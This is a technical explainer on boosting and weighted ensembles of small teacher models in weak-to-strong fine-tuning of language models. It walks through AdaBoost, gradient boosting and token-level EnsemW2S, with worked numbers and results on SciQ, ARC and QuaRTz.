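# Boosting and adaptive ensembles of weak teacher models in weak-to-strong training

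## Weak-to-strong training and the case for several teachers

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a large language model on answers written by a smaller, less accurate model. The large model has already learned general language from a huge body of text (pre-training), and fine-tuning trains it further on examples of one task. The small model is the weak teacher, also called the weak expert or weak supervisor, and the large model is the strong student. The student often ends up more accurate than its teacher.

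The teacher can be an ensemble, a group of small models that label the same questions together by voting or averaging their probabilities. Boosting builds an ensemble one model at a time, with each new model focused on what the earlier ones got wrong. Only a few groups have tried this in weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) boosted small models that answer yes or no. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that write their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both groups started from an experiment that OpenAI published in 2023.

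### The experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study people supervising an AI system more capable than they are, a situation that did not yet exist. They used the following procedure for a task with known answers.

1. Split the labeled examples in half. Questions that share a passage or a premise stay in the same half, so the teacher never labels near-copies of its own training questions.
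2. Fine-tune a small pre-trained model on the first half, with the true labels. This is the weak teacher.
3. Have the teacher answer the second half, and ignore the true labels there. On yes/no tasks the teacher's probabilities serve as the labels, so a label might be "80% yes" instead of a bare "yes".
4. Fine-tune a large pre-trained model on the second half with the teacher's labels. This is the strong student.
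5. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

A separate test set with true labels then scores all three models.

Step 4 gives the student no information about which labels are wrong, so a student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large pre-trained model would already represent the task internally (whether a statement about science is true, for example), so that imperfect labels would only have to direct it to that representation. They found evidence of both outcomes. Students often agreed with their teachers more than the teachers agreed with the correct answers, a sign that the students had copied some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

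### What the small model stands for

The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the large one for a future system more capable than they are. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, states that people will be "weak supervisors" compared with superhuman models.

The analogy is loose in several places, and Burns and colleagues name two that could make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text, so they may easily copy a human supervisor's errors. Current large models get no particular practice at predicting the errors of small ones. The second problem is leakage, because the pre-training text almost certainly includes simple science questions much like the test questions, so the student has in a sense already seen people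 answer them. Knowledge that no human ever wrote down might be harder to draw out.

A ceiling model is also only available in experiments, because it trains on true labels, and nobody has those when people cannot judge the answers. Agrawal and colleagues try to bring the experiment closer to that case with an easy-hard split. The teachers train on easy questions, which people can label reliably, and then label hard ones for the student. The hard questions still have known answers, since otherwise nobody could score the student.

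### Measuring the gain

The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. PGR can fall outside that range, and it is unstable when teacher and ceiling are close together, because it is then a ratio of two small differences.

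Ensembles also complicate the PGR because they change the teacher's accuracy, which appears twice in the formula. Suppose an ensemble raises the teacher's accuracy from 60% to 65% and the student's from 70% to 72%. The PGR falls from 50% to 7/15, or about 47%, when measured against the ensemble, but rises to 60% when measured against the original single teacher. A PGR for an ensemble is therefore hard to interpret unless the student's accuracy is reported with it.

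Burns and colleagues ran the procedure with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on reward modeling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. On the language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Chess students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Reward-modeling students recovered roughly 10%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels, raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. Stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked, which Burns and colleagues describe as cheating, added about 15 percentage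 points of PGR on the language benchmarks compared with training to the end.

Researchers have changed both the models and the training methods since those first results. The effect also appears in reasoning, although weak supervision usually closes only part of the gap, according to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). Some newer methods drop the fixed set of teacher labels. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained only on mathematics with help from a small expert model went from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other methods, such as *Trust Functions* (2026), keep a single teacher and try to learn which of its labels to trust. An ensemble of teachers has to compete with these methods as well as with the plain 2023 procedure.

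### Why more than one teacher might help

Sang and colleagues interpret the 2023 results to mean that a better teacher helps the student a good deal, while a bigger student under the same teacher gains little. This is a fair reading of the chess results, but it fits the language benchmarks less clearly, since larger students also recovered more of the gap there. If the reading is right, improving the labels should help more than enlarging the student, and combining several models is an old way to get better labels from mediocre predictors. Agrawal and colleagues also argue for several teachers on the grounds that human supervisors come in groups, and specialists in different fields can catch what the others miss.

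How much a majority vote improves on a single teacher depends on how the teachers' errors overlap. Suppose three teachers each answer 70% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, so that one teacher's mistake on a question doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of five such teachers would be right 83.7% of the time. If the three teachers instead make identical errors, they always vote the same way, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one teacher.

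Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the three teachers behave as one model on half the questions and independently on the rest, the vote reaches 74.2%. But the possible range is much wider. Out of 100 questions, each teacher misses 30, for 90 misses in all. If no two teachers miss the same question, the other two outvote every miss and the ensemble scores 100%. If exactly two teachers miss every question that anyone misses, the ensemble gets 45 questions wrong and scores 55%, well below any of its members. The teachers' individual accuracies do not determine which of these happens.

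Small language models seem to share many of their errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. Sang and colleagues combined 17 copies of GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, after training each on its own random resample of the data. A single copy scored 66.1% and the ensemble 68.9%. Seventeen independent voters of that single-copy accuracy would be right about 92% of the time. Resampling may have left the individual members a little weaker than 66.1%, but even at 60% each, independent voters would reach 80%. Most of the errors must therefore be common to most of the members. That is not very surprising, since all 17 began as the same pre-trained model and learned from overlapping samples of the same questions. This shared background also weakens the comparison with a panel of human specialists, who trained at different schools.

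An equal vote can even make results worse. Agrawal and colleagues compared one small model with an equal-weight vote of five, across two model sizes, three datasets and two ways of splitting the data. In those twelve comparisons, the vote never gained more than one percentage point and lost as much as 5.4 (from 61.7% to 56.3% on mathematics questions with the larger model). One plausible reason is that some of the five were worse than the first, and an equal vote gives them the same weight.

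Nobody can tell from the labels alone how much error the teachers share. When three teachers all answer "yes", they may all be right or all be wrong. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that learn linearly and minimize squared error. Disagreement among teachers reveals how their errors differ, but not any error common to all of them, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Finding the common error requires some true labels.

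There are three main ways to build or combine the group. Bagging trains the members independently on random resamples of the labeled data, then averages their outputs or takes a vote. Boosting trains them one after another, gives more weight to examples that earlier members missed, and usually gives more accurate members more weight in the final vote, as the classic AdaBoost algorithm does. Learned weighting keeps the members fixed and adjusts how much each one counts, for instance while the student trains. All three take more compute than one small teacher, so the natural comparison is a single larger teacher that uses the same compute.

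### The test questions

A teacher's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate random guessing would be. A teacher with 50% accuracy is no better than chance on two-option questions, but it is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

| Task | Subject | Options | Guessing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, as yes/no | school and introductory college science | 2 | 50% |
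| QuaRTz | how one quantity changes with another | 2 | 50% |
| ARC | grade-school science exams | 3 to 5, average 4.0 | about 25% |
| math-mc | mathematics | apparently 4 | about 25% |
| MMLU mathematics | elementary, high-school and college mathematics | 4 | 25% |

SciQ is a set of 13,679 science questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, that Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) collected from paid online workers for *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*. In weak-to-strong work, the model instead sees a question and one proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. For example, one question asks what kind of organism people use to make cheese and yogurt. The label is 1 if the proposed answer is "mesophilic organisms" and 0 if it is "viruses". Both Burns and colleagues and Sang and colleagues keep as many right pairs as wrong ones for each question, so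 guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

*QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) needs no conversion because its questions already have two options. It contains 3,864 questions about everyday relationships, such as whether a weaker sunscreen protects better or worse. Half are reversed versions of the other half ("less rain" in place of "more rain"), so a model cannot do well by matching words alone.

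In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered ARC's 7,787 questions from real school exams. Most have four options. The clearest guide to the chance level on math-mc is the 24.7% that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored before any fine-tuning, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Agrawal and colleagues use only the mathematics sections of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, to test models trained on math-mc.

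Splitting questions into easy and hard can push scores below chance. For ARC and QuaRTz, Agrawal and colleagues rate difficulty by training a small model on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and rotating until every question has been tested. Questions the small model misses count as hard. The hard set therefore consists partly of questions that small models tend to get wrong, which probably explains why a 410-million-parameter teacher scored only 18% to 19% on the hard ARC questions, where random guessing would score about 25%.

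## Boosting teachers that answer yes or no

Teachers that answer only yes or no are the easiest to boost, because the standard algorithm, AdaBoost, fits that case exactly. Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced it in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* to combine weak learners, which do slightly better than guessing, into one accurate ensemble. An earlier boosting method of Freund's required the user to know beforehand how far above chance each learner would be. AdaBoost measures this in every round and adapts to it, hence the name.

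### How AdaBoost works

Let each label and each teacher's answer be +1 for yes and −1 for no. AdaBoost runs on n labeled examples as follows.

1. Give every example a weight of 1/n, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Train a teacher on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that the teacher gets wrong. This sum is its weighted error, ε.
4. Set the teacher's vote weight to α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
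5. Multiply the weight of each missed example by e^α and the weight of each correct one by e^(−α). Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Return to step 2 with the new weights. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when a new teacher's weighted error reaches 50%.

To answer a new question, the ensemble adds the vote weight α of each teacher that answers yes and subtracts the α of each teacher that answers no. A positive total means yes. A teacher with 50% weighted error has a vote weight of zero, and the weight grows as the error shrinks. In step 2, a neural network can scale its training updates by each example's weight. For learners that can't do this, Freund and Schapire suggest randomly sampling a new training set, with heavier examples more likely to be drawn.

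If a teacher misses three of ten examples that each have weight 0.10, its weighted error is 0.30 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.42. Step 5 raises the weight of each missed example to 0.153 and lowers the weight of each correct one to 0.065. Dividing these weights by their sum, 0.917, gives 0.167 for each missed example and 0.071 for each correct one.

The three missed examples now hold half the total weight, and the seven correct ones hold the other half. After every round, whatever the error was, the latest teacher scores exactly 50% on the new weights. A copy of it would therefore add nothing, so the next teacher has to learn a different pattern in the data.

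Suppose that goes well. The second teacher misses only two examples, both among the seven that the first got right, for a weighted error of 0.143 and a vote weight of 0.90. The third also misses only two, both among the five that both earlier teachers got right, for a weighted error of 0.083 and a vote weight of 1.20. No two teachers miss the same example, and the largest vote weight, 1.20, is less than the other two combined (0.42 + 0.90 = 1.32). Any two teachers can therefore outvote the third, so the ensemble gets all ten examples right.

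Freund and Schapire proved a limit on how many training examples the ensemble can get wrong:

training error ≤ the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε))

In the example, the limit is 0.917 after the first round, when the true error is 0.30, and 0.35 after three rounds, when the true error is zero. The limit becomes useful only over many rounds. If every teacher had a weighted error of 0.30, each round would multiply the limit by 0.917, and it would fall below 0.10 after 27 rounds. With ten examples, an error below 0.10 means no mistakes.

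The guarantee covers only the training examples, and it depends on each new teacher staying below 50% error as the weighted examples look less and less like the original data. Freund and Schapire expected these errors to rise in practice. Their separate bound for new examples gets weaker as the ensemble grows and as its members become more complex, and they suggest choosing the members from a simple class of rules.

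### Gradient boosting

In gradient boosting, each new model trains to predict the ensemble's remaining error, whereas AdaBoost changes how much each example counts. Suppose the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the ensemble gives a true "yes" a score of 0.6. The next model trains to output the remaining 0.4 on that example. The ensemble then adds the new model's output, scaled down by a fixed step size. With a step size of 0.5 and a new model that outputs exactly 0.4, the score would rise to 0.8. For squared error, the remaining error is the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so each round is one step of gradient descent.

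AdaBoost belongs to the same family. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, describe it as gradient descent on the loss e^(−z), where z is the label times the ensemble's total vote. A large positive z means that the ensemble confidently agrees with the label. AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to this loss, so examples where the ensemble confidently disagrees with the label get very large weights, which matters a good deal when some labels are wrong.

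### Three rounds with GPT-2-small

Sang and colleagues tried both methods on the yes/no version of SciQ. They split 10,000 questions in half. Each question gave two question-answer pairs, so the teachers trained on 10,000 pairs and labeled another 10,000 for the students. The test set had 2,000 pairs. The teachers were always GPT-2-small, and the students were the larger GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL. Each boosted ensemble had three members.

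| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-2-small | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| AdaBoost, three rounds | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Gradient boosting, three rounds | 69.5% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 67.9% |

AdaBoost gave the teacher two more correct answers out of 2,000, and all three students got slightly worse. Gradient boosting raised the teacher's accuracy by one percentage point, while one student improved, one stayed level and one declined. On 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about one point, so these changes are too small to mean much. None of the students beat its single teacher, even before boosting, so there was hardly any weak-to-strong gain for a better teacher to build on.

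The individual teachers show why the AdaBoost ensemble's accuracy barely changed. They scored 68.5%, 63.8% and 52%, the last close to a coin flip. Vote weights based on these accuracies would be about 0.39, 0.28 and 0.04. If each teacher cast a plain yes or no, the first would outvote the other two combined on every question, so the ensemble would give the same answers as a single GPT-2-small. (This is only a rough reconstruction, because Sang and colleagues calculate the vote weights from training errors, which they don't list.) With gradient boosting, accuracy declined more slowly from one member to the next (69.2%, 68.9%, 66.8%, 62.0% and 54.2%), and the ensemble peaked at two or three members before it got worse.

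Sang and colleagues plotted the training loss of the first three AdaBoost teachers and found that only the first teacher's loss fell properly. They attribute this to the later teachers concentrating on difficult examples and failing to learn the dataset as a whole. In their account, any gains the ensemble made came from a minority of unusual questions, which didn't help the students. This explanation is plausible and fits the collapse in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the reweighting itself caused the problem or whether better training settings would have fixed the later teachers.

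The baseline is also inconsistent. The same paper reports 66.1% for a single GPT-2-small in its bagging experiment and 68.5% in its boosting experiment, although the boosting experiment reuses the earlier setup. This 2.4-point gap is more than twice the largest boosting gain. The first member of the gradient-boosted ensemble, which had no earlier model to correct, scored 69.2%. Gradient boosting added 0.3 points to that score, compared with 1.0 point over the 68.5% baseline.

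These two baselines give a small test of how much a better teacher helps. Replacing the 66.1% teacher with the 68.5% one raised the medium student from 65.9% to 67.2%, the large student from 67.6% to 68.0%, and the XL student from 68.2% to 68.5%. Since 2.4 more points of teacher accuracy raised the largest student by only 0.3 points, AdaBoost's 0.1-point gain in teacher accuracy was unlikely to produce a visible improvement.

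### A more favorable result on the same dataset

Agrawal and colleagues also ran AdaBoost on SciQ and reported much better results. Student accuracy was up to 14% higher than with a single teacher, and the average improvement was 6.52% on random splits and 3% on easy-hard splits. They tested ten teacher-student pairs drawn from the four GPT-2 sizes and Qwen1.5-1.8B. They trained up to ten teachers per ensemble and, for each pair, reported the round with the best student.

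The table gives the student accuracies behind these averages, taken from Agrawal and colleagues' round-by-round results. "Boosted" means the best round with two or more teachers.

| Teacher | Student | Random split: single | Random split: boosted | Easy-hard split: single | Easy-hard split: boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | GPT-2-medium | 59.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2-small | GPT-2-large | 59.1% | 65.7% | 38.5% | 39.5% |
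| GPT-2-small | GPT-2-XL | 62.0% | 66.3% | 42.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-2-small | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 64.6% | 73.4% | 40.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large | 62.6% | 68.5% | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-XL | 65.5% | 68.7% | 44.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2-medium | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 72.2% | 75.7% | 43.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-2-large | GPT-2-XL | 68.2% | 68.8% | 45.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-2-large | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 74.9% | 76.6% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
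| GPT-2-XL | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 73.3% | 76.1% | 50.4% | 51.9% |

The headline percentages are relative gains. The "14%" is a rise from 64.6% to 73.4%, or 8.8 percentage points. Averaged over the ten pairs, the gain is about 4.3 points on the random split and 1.4 on the easy-hard split. The random-split gains are still substantial, and in one case (GPT-2-medium teaching GPT-2-large) the student finished slightly above its ceiling of 68.1%.

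The easy-hard results are much weaker. When GPT-2-small taught the two largest students, GPT-2-XL and Qwen1.5-1.8B, even the best boosted round fell short of the single teacher. Nearly all the easy-hard scores are also below the 50% expected from guessing, including those of a student that improved from 38.8% to 40.4%. The reason is probably the same as on ARC, except that GPT-2 rated the difficulty here.

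### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the baselines. As a single teacher, GPT-2-small scored about 68.5% in Sang and colleagues' boosting experiment and about 61% in Agrawal and colleagues'. Both groups used it to teach GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL. Those students reached 67.2%, 68.0% and 68.5% without boosting in Sang and colleagues' experiment, and 64.1%, 65.7% and 66.3% with boosting in Agrawal and colleagues'. The comparison is rough because the test sets may differ. But Agrawal and colleagues' weaker single teacher left much more room for boosting to help, and some of the accuracy it gained may be accuracy that a better-trained single model would have had anyway.

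The training settings are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Sang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs for up to five epochs (passes through the data), stopping when validation accuracy no longer improved. Agrawal and colleagues trained for three epochs with a tuned learning rate.

The later teachers also behaved differently in Agrawal and colleagues' random-split runs. Each new GPT-2-small had a weighted error between about 27% and 34% for all ten rounds, with nothing like the collapse to 52%, so its vote counted roughly as much as the others'. Ten useful teachers should do better than one useful teacher and two that contribute little, and this is the most encouraging part of the EnsemW2S result. Even so, voting improved the teacher's own accuracy only slightly, from 61.0% for a single GPT-2-small to an average of 62.1% for the ensemble over the nine boosted rounds. AdaBoost's bound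 on training error doesn't guarantee an improvement here, because for these ten rounds it is about 37%, which is worse than the first teacher's 28.7% error.

The students improved far more than their teachers did, and it isn't obvious why. Adding a second teacher raised the ensemble's accuracy from 61.0% to 61.3% and the GPT-2-large student's from 59.1% to 65.7%. With a third teacher, the ensemble reached 61.4%, but the student fell to 62.0%. Either the errors in the ensemble's labels were easier for the student to copy in some rounds than in others, or student accuracy varies by several points between training runs. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the reported gains are about as large as these swings.

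With GPT-2-small teaching Qwen1.5-1.8B, however, all nine boosted rounds beat the single teacher, by 6.5 points on average. A lucky round can't explain that, although an unlucky baseline run could. Qwen's ceiling was 84.2%, against 66.5% to 70.7% for the GPT-2 students, so Qwen had much more to gain from better labels. The boosting experiment by Sang and colleagues had no comparable student, so their null result is only weak evidence about that case.

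### Language models as weak learners

AdaBoost worked best with crude learners such as decision stumps, rules that look at a single feature of the input. A stump can't fit the whole training set, so it always leaves many errors for the next round, and reweighting the examples easily produces a different stump. A fine-tuned language model can fit the whole training set, leaving few errors, and reweighting the examples doesn't easily change what it learns.

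AdaBoost reweights examples using only training errors, which can be much rarer than test errors. In Agrawal and colleagues' random-split experiment, the GPT-2-large teacher missed 3.4% of its training examples but 32.7% of the test examples. After the first round, AdaBoost shifts half of the total weight onto the missed training examples, making each about 15 times heavier. On the easy-hard split, the same kind of model missed only about 0.3% of its training examples, so half the weight fell on three in every 1,000. The next teacher then learns largely from a few unusual examples, and the weights don't reflect the many questions that the model would get wrong on new data.

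Reweighting also has less effect on a model that can memorize its training data. A network that fits every training example has zero error under any set of weights, so changing the weights does little to change what it learns. Every teacher also starts from the same pre-trained model. Each new teacher is therefore either nearly identical to the earlier ones or, as in Sang and colleagues' later rounds, fails to learn at all.

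The EnsemW2S results fit this account in part. GPT-2-XL, which missed 24.4% of its training examples in the first round, gained the most as a teacher. Its ensembles averaged 70.1%, against 67.3% for the single model. In later rounds its weighted error rose to between 30% and 39%, much as Freund and Schapire expected. The ensembles of GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, which had fitted their training data more closely, gained about half a point on average. GPT-2-small fits less well, because it had the most training errors (28.7%) but gained only about one point.

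Both groups calculated the weighted error on the examples that the teacher had trained on, which it may have memorized. Measuring the error on held-out questions would avoid this problem but leave fewer labeled questions for training.

Theory gives little assurance that the ensemble will be accurate on new questions. Agrawal and colleagues appeal to margins, which measure how decisively the weighted vote favors the correct label on training examples. AdaBoost tends to widen these margins even after the training error reaches zero, which helps explain why it often avoids overfitting with simple learners. But the bounds that relate margins to test accuracy also include a penalty for the complexity of each member. For a network with more than 100 million parameters trained on around 10,000 examples, that penalty is likely to be much larger than the other terms.

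### When some labels are wrong

In these experiments the teachers train on true labels, but human supervisors make mistakes, and AdaBoost handles wrong labels badly. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and every teacher answers those examples correctly, so AdaBoost counts these answers as errors. If the weighted error is 30% in every round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each mislabeled example by 1.67 per round. After five rounds, each has about 13 times its starting weight, and together they hold about 13% of the total.

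Long and Servedio proved that the damage can be much worse than this. Their construction needs only four examples, all with the true label yes, and two fixed classifiers that give scores between −1 and 1. The first classifier is right on all four examples, with full confidence on one and slight confidence on the other three. The second gives a score of 0 to the example on which the first is fully confident. It gives a clear yes to one of the remaining three and a slight no to the other two. Relying on the first classifier alone gets everything right, and without noise AdaBoost learns to do so.

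If each label is then flipped with some small probability, the confident example sometimes carries the label no. AdaBoost's exponential loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, so the loss is lowest when the ensemble gives less weight to the first classifier and relies more on the second. The ensemble then gets two of the four examples wrong, which is no better than guessing. Long and Servedio showed that such a dataset exists for every noise rate above zero and below 50%, and for a broad class of boosting methods besides AdaBoost. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total vote weight prevents the failure.

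Researchers disagree about the cause. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that it is the use of linear separators, which classify by adding up weighted scores, rather than the loss or the boosting algorithm. A vote among teachers is also a linear separator. But language models trained afresh each round are far more flexible than two fixed classifiers, so the four-example case is better read as a warning than as a prediction for GPT-2.

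A milder version of the problem may arise even when every label is correct. SciQ questions test factual knowledge, and a small model that didn't learn a fact in pre-training can't predict the label from the question, so a correct label looks as arbitrary to it as a flipped one. AdaBoost keeps adding weight to such questions, and the next teacher can only memorize them or get them wrong. That would explain why Sang and colleagues' third teacher could not reduce its training loss and scored 52%.

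## Boosting teachers that write answers token by token

Most language models write their answers instead of choosing between yes and no. A model reads the question and the answer so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, and repeats until it picks an end marker. EnsemW2S, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, boosts small models at the token level, treating each token of a training answer as AdaBoost treats a whole example.

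### Why the yes/no method does not carry over

AdaBoost discards any teacher whose weighted error reaches 50%, because random guessing does as well on a yes/no question. But a random guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is right only once in 50,000 tries on average, so a small model that misses 60% of the answer tokens is still far better than chance. AdaBoost's formula would give this model a vote weight of ½ ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.20, and so count its answers as evidence for the opposite, even though a token has no single opposite.

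A large vocabulary also lets the right token win a vote without a majority. Suppose five equally weighted teachers choose the next token, and two of them choose the right one. If the other three choose three different wrong tokens, the right token wins with two votes. If they all choose the same wrong token, that token wins three to two. On yes/no questions, only the second case can happen because there is only one wrong answer. A teacher's error rate is the same in both cases, which is the main weakness in the theory behind EnsemW2S.

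Answers also vary in length and wording, so there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over them. For example, one teacher might write "a weaker sunscreen" and another "the one with less protection".

Errors also spread from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model got each token right 90% of the time, independently, it would get a whole ten-token answer right only about 35% of the time. But the errors are not independent, because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that starts with "less" where "more" is correct will usually continue with the wrong answer.

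### Training the teachers

The inputs to training are a small pre-trained model and a set of questions with correct answers. In the easy-hard setup, the questions are the easy ones.

1. Give every answer token a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in all the training answers together. Question tokens get no weight.
2. Measure the pre-trained error, ε_pre. This is the share of answer tokens that the small model gets wrong before any fine-tuning.
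3. Draw n answer tokens at random, with replacement, so that heavier tokens come up more often.
4. Put the drawn tokens back into their answers and fine-tune a new teacher on them, masking the answer tokens that were not drawn.
5. Add up the weights of all the answer tokens that the new teacher gets wrong. This is its weighted error, ε.
6. If ε is at least as large as ε_pre, drop this teacher and stop.
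7. Otherwise give the teacher the vote weight α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre)).
8. Multiply the weight of each missed token by e^α, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
9. Return to step 3.

Agrawal and colleagues allow at most five rounds and use a validation set to decide how many teachers to keep.

In steps 2 and 5, the model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct earlier tokens, so a mistake at one position can't cause mistakes at later ones. This makes the error easy to measure, but the measurement leaves out how mistakes spread when the teachers write answers by themselves. As in the yes/no experiments, the weighted error is also measured on data that the teacher trained on and may have memorized.

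Masking keeps the computation in step 4 manageable. The model reads the complete question and answer once, and only the drawn tokens count toward the training loss. If each drawn token were a separate training example, the model would have to process the whole question again for each one. For the answer "mesophilic organisms", the draw might include "organisms" but not the pieces of "mesophilic". The teacher still reads "mesophilic" as context for predicting "organisms", but its predictions of the pieces of "mesophilic" are left out of the loss.

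In the first round all the weights are equal, so drawing n times with replacement from n tokens misses about 37% of them. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the first teacher learns from only about 63% of the distinct answer tokens. That teacher is also the single-teacher baseline, so the baseline may be a little weaker than a small model with ordinary fine-tuning.

Equal token weights also favor long answers, since a ten-token answer starts with ten times the weight of a one-token answer. In their theoretical appendix, Agrawal and colleagues mention the option of weighting whole answers first, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

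### Writing labels for the student

To label a new question, the teachers write one answer together. At each position, every teacher reads the question and the tokens written so far, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. The algorithm multiplies each teacher's probabilities by its vote weight, adds them up, rescales the result to sum to 1, and samples the next token from it. This deals with the differences in length and wording, because every teacher predicts the same position of the same answer. It also requires the teachers to share one vocabulary, which they do because they are copies of the same model.

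For example, suppose a teacher with a vote weight of 0.81 gives "more" a probability of 0.5 and "less" 0.3, and a teacher with a vote weight of 0.41 gives "more" 0.2 and "less" 0.7. The mixture gives "more" 40% and "less" 43%, because the second teacher's stronger preference for "less" outweighs its lower vote weight. If each teacher's whole vote went to its most probable token, "more" would win by 0.81 to 0.41. Since the algorithm samples from the mixture instead of taking the most probable token, it would write "more" 40% of the time and some other token besides these two about 17% of the time.

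If the ensemble samples a wrong token, all its members have to continue from it, including those that gave it almost no probability, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the answer. Agrawal and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their work that the weighted mixture reduces this risk. That is plausible to the extent that the mixture makes each wrong token less likely, but the algorithm has no way to correct a wrong token after sampling it.

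On multiple-choice questions, the algorithm can replace the written answer with the listed option that has the lowest negative log-likelihood, meaning the most probable one. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as comparing each option with the generated answer, but they don't give the calculation. The score is normally the sum of −ln(probability) over an option's tokens, so longer options tend to do worse unless the sum is divided by the length. An option with three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores 2.08, compared with 0.69 for an option with one such token.

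Because of this last step, boosting improves the student's labels only indirectly. It reduces errors on single tokens, but a label changes only when a different option ranks first. For a boosted ensemble of the smallest model on QuaRTz, token accuracy rose from 18% to 26%, but option accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

The student then trains on the labeled hard questions. In the main experiments, Agrawal and colleagues also gave it the easy questions with their true answers, which Burns and colleagues did not do in the original procedure. Agrawal and colleagues left out the easy data in their experiments with Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes, to allow a closer comparison with that work.

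### The vote weight

The vote weight in step 7 replaces the one from SAMME, a 2009 extension of AdaBoost to more than two classes. SAMME uses α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(c − 1), where c is the number of classes. Without the ln(c − 1) term, a teacher needs an error below 50% to get a positive vote. With it, the teacher only needs a lower error than random guessing, which is 75% with four classes. With two classes the term is zero, and the formula gives the usual AdaBoost votes, apart from a factor of two that doesn't affect the outcome.

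For a language model, the classes are the vocabulary tokens, and the added term becomes so large that it hides the differences between teachers. The table compares the two formulas for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a pre-trained error of 0.6.

| Teacher's weighted error | Vote with ln(c − 1) | Vote with pre-trained error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 10.4 | 0 |

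Under the older formula, the teacher with 40% error gets only 4% more weight than the teacher with 50% error. Under the new one it gets twice as much, and a teacher no better than the pre-trained model gets zero weight. The new formula is the older one with ε_pre in place of the error of random guessing. The weight is the log of the factor by which fine-tuning raised the teacher's odds of being right. In the first row, the odds rise from 0.4/0.6 to 0.6/0.4, a factor of 2.25, and ln 2.25 is 0.81.

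The change also affects the training data, because the same α sets the new token weights. If the teacher misses four of ten equally weighted answer tokens, step 8 with the new formula multiplies the weight of each missed token by 2.25. After rescaling, the four missed tokens hold 60% of the total weight. With the older formula, step 8 would multiply their weights by about 75,000, which would give them 99.998% of the total, and the next teacher would train almost entirely on the last teacher's mistakes.

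After every round, the latest teacher has a weighted error of exactly ε_pre on the new weights, whatever its error was on the old ones, just as the latest teacher in AdaBoost always has an error of 50%. This is where the 60% in the example comes from. From the second round on, the stopping rule therefore requires a new teacher to do better on the new weights than the previous teacher does.

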